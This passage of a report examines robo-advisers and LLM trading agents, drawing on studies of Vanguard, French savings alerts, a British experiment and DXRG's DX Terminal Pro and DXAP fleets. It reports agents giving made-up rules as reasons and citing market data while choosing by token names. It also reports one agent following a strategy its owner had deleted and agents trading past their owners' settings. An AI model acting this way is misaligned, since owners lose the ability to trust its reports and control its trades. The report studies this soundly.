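| Negative on average since joining | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Positive in the previous month | Just under 0.35% | 0.45% |
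| Negative in the previous month | Just under 0.35% | 0.58% |

Losses clearly led some clients to quit, but not many. Even with a low-retention adviser, about 994 of every 1,000 clients stayed in the month after a loss. These losses did not happen in a crash, and the data end in 2018, before the much faster falls of March 2020 and April 2025, so the quitting rates may be a poor guide to either episode. The logins from 2008 suggest that many clients would check their accounts in a crash, which is a much smaller step than leaving the adviser.

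Clients with less money invested were more likely to leave. In the 2020 draft, about 76% of Vanguard clients with less than $500,000 in the service were still enrolled after four years, compared with almost 90% of those with $1 million to $5 million. The wealthier group had dedicated advisers, while the smaller investors shared a pool of advisers. This fits the idea that personal contact keeps clients, though wealth could affect quitting in many other ways.

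More than 95% of clients who quit the service studied by Greig and colleagues gave a reason. The most common was a wish to manage their own money (29%), while 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of low-retention advisers gave these two reasons more often, while clients of high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost and performance.

### What the human advisers did

Advisers who kept more clients spent more time with them, averaging 133 minutes a year versus 115. The difference came from meetings that the advisers arranged, and they arranged more of them in good markets. Low-retention advisers became more active after markets had fallen, when some of their clients were already uneasy. Their clients also spent more time on the website (467 minutes a year versus 401) and logged in disproportionately often in falling markets.

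Greig and colleagues explain part of the effect with a model in which clients learn about the service from its returns. They estimate that a client who joins with a high-retention adviser is as confident as if they had already seen about 20 years of results, compared with about 12 years for a client with a low-retention adviser. The first month's return is therefore one observation added to the equivalent of 240 or 144 earlier ones. If that return is 5 percentage points below expectations, the client's estimate of the average monthly return falls by about 0.02 points with the high-retention adviser and 0.03 with the low-retention one.

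Most of the estimated benefit to clients comes from a steady satisfaction with being enrolled that does not depend on returns. The researchers calculate that a client would need a payment of 9.6% of initial wealth to accept a low-retention adviser instead of a high-retention one. But they infer this satisfaction from clients' decisions to stay, so an adviser who was merely good at talking clients out of leaving would also appear to satisfy them.

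The advisers worked for the firm that collected the fees, and Greig and colleagues estimate that the lower quitting rate was worth about 0.26% of client assets to the firm. Clients who stay calm in an ordinary downturn will often benefit too, but the same reassurance could keep them in a service that overcharges them or is based on a misunderstanding of their needs. The study shows that human contact improved retention, but it does not show whether clients became better at spotting faults.

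### Sensible trust or unpunished neglect

Clients' low attention to these accounts has two plausible explanations. They may have examined a simple, diversified product, judged it sound and sensibly stopped spending time on it, or they may have lost interest and been lucky that nothing went badly wrong.

Clients spent the most time on the service at the start, when they had the most to learn about it, which supports the idea that their trust was sensible. Clients who had paid high fund charges before joining, and so had more to gain from index funds, were also less likely to quit. Because the software handled rebalancing, most clients would have gained little from checking often.

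Other evidence is equally consistent with neglect. Clients' attention would also fade if the novelty wore off. Some clients left after a single losing month, which is almost no guide to the quality of a diversified portfolio. If they had trusted the product because they understood it, an ordinary market fall should not have changed their minds. Rising share prices over much of the period would also have made many faults hard to see. For example, a retiree with far too much in shares would have had a pleasing balance for years.

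A good test of client oversight would count how many clients noticed a known fault, such as a wrong fee or a misrecorded answer about risk. None of the three field studies includes such a fault, although regulators have found faults at other robo-advisers. It seems reasonable that clients did not watch every market movement, but there is much less reason to think they would have caught an error in the mandate or the charges.

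### Why neglect was cheap

These clients lost little by not watching their portfolios, mainly because the portfolios were diversified. Vanguard's service put about 95% of clients' money in mutual funds, most of them index funds that each held many securities. After clients joined, their exposure to risks specific to particular investments fell by 27.6%. One bad company could do little damage, and the algorithm could not gamble on currencies or individual shares.

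Diversification also limited the cost of some mistakes. Suppose a client who should have 40% in shares has 60% instead. If shares fall by 30% and bonds hold their value, the error costs 6% of the portfolio, or about $24,000 on the median Vanguard portfolio. The client still has most of the money and has time to correct the mix. In a copy-trading account with positions worth five times the deposit, a 20% fall would wipe out the deposit.

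The software also did some of the upkeep that clients might have neglected. Vanguard placed each client on one of five "glide paths", schedules for changing the mix of shares and bonds as a goal approaches. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes a more detailed version at Wealthfront, a US service with no human advisers. Its portfolios held fewer shares for older clients and more for wealthier ones. In the paper's model of who gains from access to the service, removing the improvement in diversification reduced the estimated benefit by 70%. This suggests that clients could gain a great deal from an automated portfolio without making clever decisions afterwards.

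Standardisation made the services easier for outsiders to check. Wealthfront gave the same portfolio to everyone with the same demographic profile and attitude to risk. Greig and colleagues sorted clients of the US hybrid service by how their share of equities changed over time, and found that 82.4% fell into a single group. One attentive client, journalist or regulator could therefore find a problem that affected thousands of others. But an error in a standard portfolio would also affect thousands of clients at once.

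A glide path can adjust a portfolio for the client's age but not for a lost job or a divorce, so the portfolio could become unsuitable even if every automatic trade went as planned.

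## Robo-advisers whose advice clients can overrule

Some robo-advisers let clients overrule their recommendations. They can wait for the client's consent before trading or trade unless the client objects. A French savings service waits for consent, and a British experiment compared the two arrangements.

### An email when the portfolio drifts

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser that a large French asset manager added to its employee savings plans in August 2017. Each year, employees in these plans divide part of their pay among funds offered by their employer. Before the robo-adviser was added, they did this without advice. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the account records.

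After the usual questionnaire, the software proposes an allocation and displays it beside the current one. If the employee accepts, the software makes the trades, and the new allocation becomes the target. After that, it trades only with the employee's agreement.

As markets move, the portfolio drifts away from the target. For each type of fund z, let w be its current share of the portfolio, w* its target share and τ the gap that the service tolerates. The employee gets an email when

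|w − w*| > τ

for at least one type of fund. The software applies a similar test to an overall risk score. The thresholds are confidential, but suppose the target for shares is 30% and the tolerated gap is 5 points. A rally that takes shares to 36% would then set off an alert, so the email is not a warning of losses like the notices that some investor-protection rules require. Employees who log in after an alert see the trades that would restore the target and can accept them. On average, they received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about one a year.

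### A comparison with people who nearly subscribed

By November 2018, about 190,000 employees had begun the sign-up procedure, but fewer than 15,000 had subscribed. Subscribers may well have been unusually interested in investing, so Bianchi and Brière compared them mainly with a random sample of 20,000 people who had begun the procedure but declined the service.

Their records run from January 2016 to June 2021. They measured how each account changed after its owner subscribed, then subtracted the change in the comparison accounts over the same months. This method, difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between accounts and the effects of events that affected everyone at once. It cannot remove the effect of a personal change, such as new enthusiasm for investing, that led someone both to subscribe and to trade more.

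The alerts allow a better test. The researchers knew the rule that triggered them, so they could work out when each decliner would have received an email, using the portfolio that person held at the time of the questionnaire as the target. A market shock pushes both groups away from their targets, but only subscribers get an email. The two groups had followed similar trends in the months before an alert, which makes it more likely that the email caused the difference afterwards.

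### How clients responded to alerts

Employees who subscribed rebalanced in about 44% of the months in which they received an alert, though some would have done so anyway. Among employees who had declined to subscribe, the chance of rebalancing rose by about 10 percentage points in months when the software would have sent an alert. The increase was about 30 points larger among subscribers, so the alert email probably accounts for most of their response.

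The 44% may understate how often people eventually dealt with the drift. Each month a portfolio was beyond a threshold is counted separately, so someone who ignored the drift in March and fixed it in April would count as one failure and one success.

The alerts also kept portfolios closer to their targets. From the month before an alert to the month after, the gap between the actual and target share of equities shrank by 0.6 percentage points among subscribers and grew by about 4 points among decliners. Decliners who traded tended to move further from their targets, perhaps because they bought after rises and sold after falls.

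Subscribers also logged in an extra 0.28 times a month, compared with an average of about once a month. The increase was 0.14 when Bianchi and Brière left out the month of subscription. The French employees still had decisions to make, while Vanguard clients who had delegated fully ended up spending less time on the website than before they joined.

In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi compares the alerts to a fitness tracker and suggests they may help people learn, though he calls lasting financial sophistication an open question. The trading records contain little sign of learning so far. Subscribers made more of the changes the software recommended, but the number they made on their own initiative did not detectably change. This does not rule out learning, since someone who had learned a lot might sensibly leave the portfolio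 alone.

Employees responded much less in falling markets, rebalancing in only 22.5% of alert months during the falls of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. After share prices fall, returning to the target usually means buying shares, which many people find hard. But when subscribers did rebalance, in any month, they followed the software's recommendation about 85% of the time, and this rate did not drop in bad markets. Those who didn't follow the advice mostly took no action and seldom traded against it.

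The login data end in November 2018, so the researchers cannot tell which clients in the 2020 crash read the recommendation and refused it and which never looked at it.

### What leaving clients in charge cost

After subscribing, employees held about 3 percentage points more in equities, compared with an average of 22%. Their annual returns after fees rose by 2.6 points relative to those of employees who declined the service. To isolate the effect of later rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière also compared subscribers with 1,295 employees who declined but whose equity share was already within 5 points of the recommended one. The difference in returns was then 1.2 points.

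These gains are surprisingly large for portfolios with less than a quarter in equities. If shares beat safer funds by 5% a year, holding 3 percentage points more in shares would add only 0.15% a year. The researchers attribute the gains to changes in exposure over time, and caution that the estimates cover a short period. When they assumed constant expected returns on each kind of risk, the estimated gain fell to between 0.5 and 1 percentage point.

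They also simulated what subscribers would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically at every alert. Returns would have improved by an average of only 0.054 percentage points a year. By June 2021, cumulative returns would have been 12.85% instead of 12.61%.

The average is small partly because gains and losses offset each other. A client with 6 points too little in shares misses a gain of 0.6% when shares rise by 10%, but avoids the same loss when they fall by 10%. With automatic rebalancing, about one subscriber in twenty would have earned at least 2.9 points a year more, and another in twenty at least 1.3 points less. Ignoring an alert therefore cost little on average, but it left some people with a risk they had not chosen.

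The benefits were also uneven. A follow-up paper, *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026), estimates that returns rose by 3.45 percentage points for an employee with €845 in the plan and 2.03 for one with €16,800. Women gained less than men and were less likely to subscribe, and the gap in subscriptions roughly doubled when the software proposed more equities. Because of their questionnaire answers, women tended to be advised to hold less in equities than men, although they had previously held about the same amount. Some women may have rejected a good recommendation, while others may have judged their own tolerance for loss more accurately than the questionnaire measured it.

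### An experiment with advice people could overrule

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, recruited 1,000 people in Britain in May 2022. Participants first chose one of five lotteries, and the researchers used these choices to estimate their attitude to risk. They could then join a ten-week investment game. About 80% gave an email address to take part, whether or not they had heard that an algorithm would help them, and 742 reached the game.

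Each player started with £50 in experimental money and could reallocate it once a week. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen players the full value of their portfolios. The initial £50 therefore had an expected value of about £6.70, so players had little real money at stake.

Each week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined what every £1 became:

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Average | Available from |
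|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Week 1 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | £1.00 | Week 1 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | £1.00 | Week 4 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | £0.92 | Week 7 |
| 40% A, 30% B, 30% C | £1.23 | £1.23 | £0.42 | £0.96 | Week 4 |

Asset A loses value as cash does under inflation, but much faster. B and C are very risky alone but partly offset each other. D looks attractive compared with any other single asset, but the mix in the last row beats it in every outcome.

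The control group decided alone. The advice group saw a recommended portfolio each week but had to enter it themselves. If they did nothing, their existing holdings carried over. In the automatic group, the algorithm implemented the recommended portfolio unless the player changed it. Everyone received weekly email reminders.

### How often players overruled the algorithm

The follow rates below come from an earlier version of the paper, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2023), *On the benefits of robo-advice in financial markets*. In that version, a player counts as following the advice if the amount in each asset was within 10% of the recommendation. The other figures come from the 2026 version.

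| | Control | Advice | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 256 | 242 | 244 |
| Followed the advice, all weeks | – | 25% | 82% |
| Followed the advice, weeks with a visit | – | 44% | 71% |
| Improved on the holdings carried over | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of balance in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | Just over 5% | Just over 5% |
| Held only A in week 10 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 35.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
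| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row uses certainty equivalents. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as highly as the gamble. Lambrecht and colleagues calculated this value per pound for each week, multiplied the ten weekly values together, and did the same for the best possible portfolios:

loss = £50 × (product of best weekly values − product of actual weekly values)

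Overruling the algorithm could not improve a player's result by this measure, because the researchers defined the best portfolio as the one that suited the player's estimated attitude to risk, and the algorithm always recommended that portfolio. The estimate came from a single lottery choice. If it was wrong, the player may have been sensible to overrule the advice, even though doing so counted as a mistake.

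Some overrides were plainly mistakes. Players in the automatic group could get D only by overruling the algorithm, and one emailed the researchers to say that D was clearly the best choice and that they would keep overruling "the bot". In about 10% of weeks, players in this group replaced the recommended portfolio with one that was worse for them than keeping their old holdings.

The figures for holding only A are harder to interpret. Lambrecht and colleagues treat it as withdrawing from the market, but the algorithm advised the two most cautious types of player to keep 89% or 93% in A during the later weeks. A player of the second most cautious type would have ended with a certainty equivalent of about £18 by following every recommendation, and £17.43 by keeping everything in A throughout. Since avoiding risk altogether would have cost less than £1, a player of this type who lost £10 must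 have taken risks badly. Holding only A would have cost a player indifferent to risk more than £30.

### How behaviour changed over the ten weeks

Everyone visited the site in the first week. By the tenth week, most people in the control and advice groups had stopped visiting, despite the reminders. The automatic group visited most often, although it had the least need to. About two-thirds of its visits were to check or confirm the portfolio, and the rest were to change it.

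Bad results made players in the automatic group more likely to depart from the advice. The researchers measured each departure as the sum of squared differences between the actual and recommended portfolio shares. Among visitors in this group, the measure averaged about 0.09. For those who had held risky assets, it was 0.05 higher after a week in which all such assets had fallen. Such weeks had no detectable effect on the advice group's departures.

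The 2023 analysis suggests that players were reacting to the loss as much as to the algorithm. In the automatic group, players tended to move away from whichever choice had just gone badly. Those who had overruled the algorithm before a bad week were about 22 percentage points more likely to follow it afterwards, while those who had followed it were about 6 points less likely to do so again.

### Consent and objection as defaults

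The advice and automatic groups received the same recommendations and had the same right to refuse them. The main difference was what happened when a player did nothing. The advice group had a consent rule, so a trade went ahead only if the player approved it, while the automatic group had an objection rule, so a trade went ahead unless the player refused it. This difference was worth £2.82 on average.

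Requiring consent cost far less in the French simulation, mainly because those portfolios changed slowly. When an alert went out, the average equity share was about 6 percentage points from its target. In the experiment, one asset could nearly triple or lose 90% in a week, so a player who skipped a week could end up with a completely different portfolio. The advice group also started with everything in A, while the French software had already put the accepted allocation in place. Automatic action is most valuable when a portfolio needs frequent correction and the software corrects it well.

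That second condition is crucial because, under an objection rule, bad recommendations also take effect when nobody checks them. Suppose 1,000 clients receive a faulty recommendation and respond as the players did to sound ones. About 250 would follow it if they had to act to accept it, compared with 820 if they had to object to stop it. Real clients might notice an obvious fault and object more often, but neither study included one.

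If clients cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, automatic action pays only when the software is reliable enough for the stakes. Suppose a good recommendation gains £10 and a bad one loses £100. With p as the chance that a recommendation is good, the average result is positive only if

10p > 100(1 − p)

so the software has to be right more than 91% of the time. If a bad recommendation loses only £10, being right just over half the time is enough. This favours automatic rebalancing among diversified funds and requiring consent for large or irreversible trades. The approval requests that many AI agents make before acting are consent rules, and they protect the user only if the user examines them.

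An objection rule must also give clients enough time to object, because a right to reject a trade within seconds would protect very few people. Players in the experiment had a week between market movements.

### Algorithm aversion and passive acceptance

Algorithm aversion could explain some of the overrides. It is the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than a person. Bianchi and Brière cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people relied more on an imperfect algorithm when they could modify it slightly. This is an argument for letting clients overrule a robo-adviser, even if they often do it badly.

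Neither study is good evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. In the British experiment, mentioning an algorithm neither attracted nor deterred players. Many people who ignored the French alerts may have been busy, or reluctant to buy shares during a crash, no matter who recommended it.

People can also accept advice too readily. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, generated by OpenAI models in spring 2024, and could revise their choice. Neither portfolio was tailored to the individual.

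Most participants (81%) revised their choice, and 95% of those moved towards the portfolio they had seen, typically about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final choices. The amount of risk participants took therefore depended partly on which portfolio the researchers had randomly assigned them. Their returns per unit of risk did not detectably improve, and adding a short explanation made no detectable difference to how far they followed the advice.

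Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that use or acceptance alone cannot show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because that depends on how well the system performs. In the British experiment, the algorithm's advice was always sound by the researchers' definition, so players who confirmed the recommended portfolio without reading it would have done as well as those who checked it first.

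## DX Terminal Pro and its 3,505 user-funded AI traders

Most of the robo-advisers in these studies moved money among diversified funds, so clients could ignore them for months with little consequence. In DX Terminal Pro, AI agents traded far more volatile assets with their owners' money and could place an order about every five minutes. DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds experimental crypto markets, ran the event for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Owners deposited ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, in 3,505 vaults, each with its own AI agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens with little value beyond their popularity. Owners wrote the agents' mandates but could not choose trades themselves.

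Most of the evidence comes from two papers by DXRG's own researchers. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, April 2026) describes the system and compares groups of owners. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) adds overall results and data from a second group of agents. The company has an interest in showing that such agents can work, but both papers report many faults, and the second reports heavy losses and retracts three of the company's earlier findings.

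### How the agents traded

Every agent ran on the same model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. About every five minutes, DXRG's software sent the model a prompt with the owner's settings and instructions, the vault's holdings, market prices and the agent's recent actions. The model had to buy a token, sell one, or record an observation without trading. Over the 21 days, it made 7.5 million of these choices, which led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain and $20 million in trading.

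Each purchase or sale cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. An agent that did this ten times with its whole balance would have lost 37%.

DXRG announced that from the seventh day it would eliminate the token with the lowest market value at set intervals, until only one remained. The ether behind each eliminated token went to buy the leading one. Holders of the eliminated token received compensation, so a collapsing price was not always a reason to sell.

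The day after the launch, DXRG (2026) said in a press release that more than 1,500 people had deposited over $6.1 million and "walked away from their keyboards". The release was promotional, and owners could still intervene in several ways.

### Settings in the prompt and limits outside it

Owners had two kinds of control over trading. One kind only changed the text the model read, while the other took effect in software the model could not overrule.

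| Control | What the owner could set | Where it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders | Trading activity, risk of the tokens, trade size, holding time and diversification, each from 1 to 5 | The model's prompt |
| Strategies | Up to eight written instructions, each with a priority and an optional expiry time | The model's prompt |
| Maximum trade | 5% to 100% of the vault's available ether | Software outside the model |
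| Maximum slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) | 0.1% to 50% | Software outside the model |
| Pausing, withdrawing and liquidating | Used at any time | Software outside the model |

The agent also had no permission to withdraw money or change the vault's settings or owner. A faulty agent could therefore lose money on bad trades but not send it elsewhere.

The maximum trade size was a hard limit on each trade but not on total losses. Even at the lowest setting of 5%, an agent that bought the maximum at 12 opportunities in a row would have spent 46% of its ether within an hour. Neither paper describes a cap on total losses.

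Owners could pause the agent, change the sliders and strategies, withdraw ether, or close the vault and order an emergency sale of its tokens. According to the April paper, they could withdraw only ether that the agent had not spent, although the press release described their capital as available for withdrawal at any time. At the highest trade-size setting, agents typically spent about 95% of the available ether on a purchase, so an owner would have had to get the tokens sold before withdrawing that money.

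Owners could not approve trades in advance or replace individual decisions. They could come close to ordering a trade by writing a high-priority strategy such as "sell 50%", which the model was prompted to carry out immediately. This worked only if the model understood the instruction correctly the next time it ran.

Owners could monitor their vault's holdings, trades and profit history, along with the agent's reasons for its decisions, according to skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, a set of instructions for connecting other AI assistants to the service. An assistant with these instructions could also change the settings or withdraw money on the owner's behalf. ClawHub's *Dx Terminal Pro*, an automated security review, warned that the assistant could do so without any built-in approval step. An owner who used such an assistant would have had two AI agents to oversee. Probably few owners did,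 as the skills.sh page recorded only three installations a week.

### Why the typical vault lost half while 92% came out

Only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit. Barton and colleagues report a median return of 0.492×, which must be the share of the deposit that was left, since most vaults lost money. The typical vault therefore lost about half its deposit, but owners as a group deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92% of what they put in.

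Both figures can be right because the median gives every vault equal weight, while larger deposits have more effect on the total. Suppose nine owners deposit 1 ether each and get back 0.49, and a tenth deposits 50 and gets back 50. The median return is then 0.49×, but the group gets back 54.4 of its 59 ether, or 92%. Large depositors may have traded cautiously or withdrawn early, or a few vaults may have won a great deal from the others. The papers do not give results by deposit size, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

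The 92% barely reflects how well the agents traded. Only agents could buy and sell these tokens during the event, so no outside buyers could bring in more ether. One owner's gain had to come mostly from other owners' losses, and fees came out of the total, so the owners could not have become richer as a group however well their agents traded.

### Which owners made money

Eighty-seven owners never used the service's chat feature but actively set their sliders and strategies through its menus. They did much better than the rest, and 41% of them finished in profit. The margin of error for such a small group is about 10 percentage points either way, but the gap from 16.2% is still much too large to be chance. This result does not show that sliders work better than words, because these owners also wrote their strategies as text.

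Owners who gave concrete instructions were also in profit more often, though the two papers describe the comparison differently. In the April paper, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings were in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. In the September paper, owners who wrote concrete, numeric instructions were in profit 4.2 times as often as "the median".

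The April version is more plausible. If "the median" means the overall rate of 16.2%, about 68% of the owners with concrete instructions must have made a profit, but both papers report that the 87 owners had the highest rate of any group, at 41%. If so, the April version implies that at most about 10% of the owners with vague instructions made a profit.

Neither comparison was randomised, so the instructions may not have caused the profits. People who write exit conditions may have more trading experience or watch their vaults more closely. Some may have added an exit condition only after their vault had gained value. Vaults with mostly Chinese strategy text also did better than those with mostly English text. This is possibly because Qwen3 understands Chinese better, but the owners also differed in how active and specific they were.

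There is also a mathematical reason to be careful. An exit rule can make a small profit more likely without improving the average result. Suppose a token's price moves as a fair gamble, and the agent sells when it has gained 10% or lost 50%. If p is the chance of reaching the gain first, then

10p = 50(1 − p)

so p is 83%. Five owners in six finish in profit, but the average return is zero before fees because the sixth loses five times as much as each of the others gains.

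A better test gives the same agent different instructions in the same market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, did this with simulated trading on historical US stock market data. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a rule to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The rule lowered the share held in stocks by 30 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9 points, compared with runs without it. Its effect on returns was unclear from six pairs of runs, and none of the rules tested improved the agent's choice of stocks.

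These results suggest that owners can limit how much risk an agent takes by writing precise instructions, which is worth doing even if the instructions don't make the agent better at picking investments.

### Conflicts between sliders and written strategies

An owner might set trading activity to 1 and then write a strategy that calls for frequent trades. The two papers differ on which instruction took priority. According to the April paper, the prompt ranked high- and medium-priority strategies above the sliders, and low-priority strategies below them. The September paper says that the sliders overrode written strategies.

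The first account describes the order written into the prompt, and the second describes how agents behaved. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent strategy text took 3.95% of their opportunities to trade, compared with 1.51%, apparently for other agents at that setting. The text therefore more than doubled the trading rate but left it far below the 16.8% typical of the highest setting. This may be partly because the prompt reserved the special force of high-priority strategies for specific orders, such as "buy now", and for conditions that had just been met, which excluded a general wish to trade often.

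DXRG's next system, DXAP, had the same five kinds of slider, but its agents often favored the user's written strategy when the two conflicted. It let users create agents to trade perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid, and Barton and colleagues followed it from June to mid-August 2026. Between 91 and 117 agents were active at a time, most of them trading play money at live prices. When the written strategy called for more trading, agents often traded far more frequently than the slider's setting.

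Other DXAP settings worked better. Each step on the risk slider was associated with an increase of about 0.4 in leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. When owners named a leverage in their strategy, the agents followed it closely. An owner could not tell from the screen which settings the agent would follow. Someone who wants no more than ten trades a day needs software outside the model to enforce that limit.

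One DXAP agent kept following a strategy after its owner had deleted it. The agent opened 31 of 32 positions under the deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. Barton and colleagues treat this as a problem with the agent's memory, which can preserve old instructions after the settings have changed. They mention other fabrications but do not say how many agents followed deleted strategies, so this may have been rare. The owner's settings page would have looked correct the whole time, so the owner could have found the fault only by reading the agent's reasons or noticing trades that no longer fitted the mandate.

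### What owners could learn from the agent's reasons

The agents' stated reasons were not always reliable. In tests before DX Terminal Pro, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the model had made up, such as "Rule A". DXRG reworded the prompt and reduced this to 3%. But according to the September paper, fabrications appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the live event and 6.1% by the end. Among decisions to do nothing, the share stayed between 41% and 54%. The two papers may count fabrications differently, so the test figures can't be reliably compared with the live ones.

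An attentive owner could recognise a rule that nobody had written, but other influences on the model were harder to see. In a separate experiment, DXRG rebuilt trading situations from the event and swapped the tokens' names while keeping the market data the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited only market data.

Text that owners had not written could also change how agents carried out their owners' mandates. In one test, DXRG moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, and many agents passed up trades because of the cost. In another version, agents at the highest activity setting traded less often than those at the middle setting (8.3% of opportunities versus 10.7%), because the model used numbers meant as loose guidance as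 if they were targets.

A single owner could hardly have found the reversed slider, because the fault was visible only by comparing agents with different settings. DXRG could compare about 2,000 test agents, and it used another AI model to classify 4,900 of their explanations. The operator of such a service can therefore detect faults that an owner could not find by watching one account, however closely.

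### An hour-long rush

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, the agents made 441 purchases in a minute. During the largest sell-off, the agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

The agents did not communicate with each other, but they all used the same model and saw the same market data. Each purchase raised the trading volume and recent gains that other agents saw next. Barton and colleagues compare this feedback to ordinary speculative crowds, but say the shared model and prompt probably made it stronger. Their data cannot separate these causes.

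Crowding worsens the price that latecomers get. The agents traded through pools that each held ether and one token. In the simplest kind of pool, trades keep the product of the two quantities constant:

x × y = k

Here x is the amount of ether, y is the number of tokens, and the price of a token is x/y. If a rush of purchases increases the ether by 50%, the number of tokens falls by a third, and the price rises to 2.25 times its starting level. The last buyer pays that higher price. If everyone then sells, the first seller gets that price and the last gets roughly the price from before the rush.

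An owner who checked the vault once a day, at a random time, had about a 4% chance of checking during the hour of the FEET rush. An owner who was watching at the time could only pause the agent, rewrite its instructions or liquidate the vault. None of these would have cancelled a completed purchase, and selling the tokens would have cost another 2.3%. A strategy written in advance, such as avoiding tokens that had just doubled in price, would have been more likely to help.

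Some of the other evidence for herding is weaker. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The event averaged about 100 blockchain actions every ten minutes across at most 12 tokens, so ordinary busy trading could often have met this threshold. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings (the number of tokens both held as a share of those either held) also rose from 0.30 to 0.47, but part of that increase was inevitable because DXRG kept eliminating tokens.

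About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. Different settings, holdings and strategies were enough to produce opposing orders from a single model.

### One risky configuration in the second fleet

DXAP agents could borrow to enlarge their positions, so a price fall could lead to liquidation. In a liquidation, the exchange closes a position because losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. Barton and colleagues found that 205 of 6,400 closed positions (3.2%) were liquidated, and that these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

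Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) with the highest trading-frequency setting. This combination accounted for about 11% of positions, and roughly 18% of those ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of all other positions. Seventy agents used it, so a single faulty agent is an unlikely explanation. None of the 411 positions with a momentum strategy and a lower frequency setting were liquidated.

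The owners chose these settings themselves, so some of the difference may come from other traits shared by owners who chose the same settings. Even so, a warning at set-up could have helped. Only DXRG had the data to write one, and an owner with one agent would otherwise have learned of the danger by losing money.

The agents also failed to adjust their borrowing to the risk. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile sixth of market conditions, although prices moved almost six times as much in the latter. In 45% of new trades, the agent stated how far the price would have to move to cause a liquidation, but its positions were the same size as in other trades. Those trades ended in liquidation more often than the rest (5.8% versus 1.2%), probably because agents tended to mention the danger when they were already being aggressive.

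An automatic exit worked better in a recalculation of the same positions. Closing each one after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Neither this rule nor the 15 others tested made the fleet profitable.

During one 48-hour period, a technical error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without their automatic protective orders. An owner relying on those orders could reasonably have stopped watching, so a missing order should trigger an alert or stop the trade from opening.

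Most of these results come from simulated accounts, which paid no slippage or funding charges (regular payments between holders of perpetual futures). The simulation also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. Real accounts could therefore have done worse with the same trades.

### Judging an AI trader by its returns

The DXAP agents did poorly. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of individual traders on Hyperliquid. Only 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of the individual traders' accounts. Four days is a short period, but the agents as a group had also lost money over June and July.

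Longer records may not help much in choosing a model. Wang tested six models in 91 runs across three periods of US stock-market history. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance element, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. Wang concludes that "a year of a single run could not tell most models apart".

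None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for exposure to the overall market and to common styles such as growth stocks. With a year of data, the standard error of alpha was typically about 7.2 percentage points, so it would take about 52 years of data to detect a shortfall of 2% a year. Wang's agents used small and mid-sized models with public prices and news, so a stronger model or one with better information might have done better.

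Live competitions also make it hard to separate skill from luck. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports that Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns after six weeks of live currency trading, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had substantial losses. Nobody can rerun those six weeks with a different random seed to check whether the ranking would hold, though currency trading may be less noisy than Wang's stock portfolios.

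DXRG's own comparison found no detectable difference between three leading models in the quality of their choices in 416 recorded trading situations. They differed in consistency. When the researchers removed the option of doing nothing and repeated the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable cost. But an owner who tests such a variable agent once before funding it will learn little about what it will do the next time.

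### How closely owners watched

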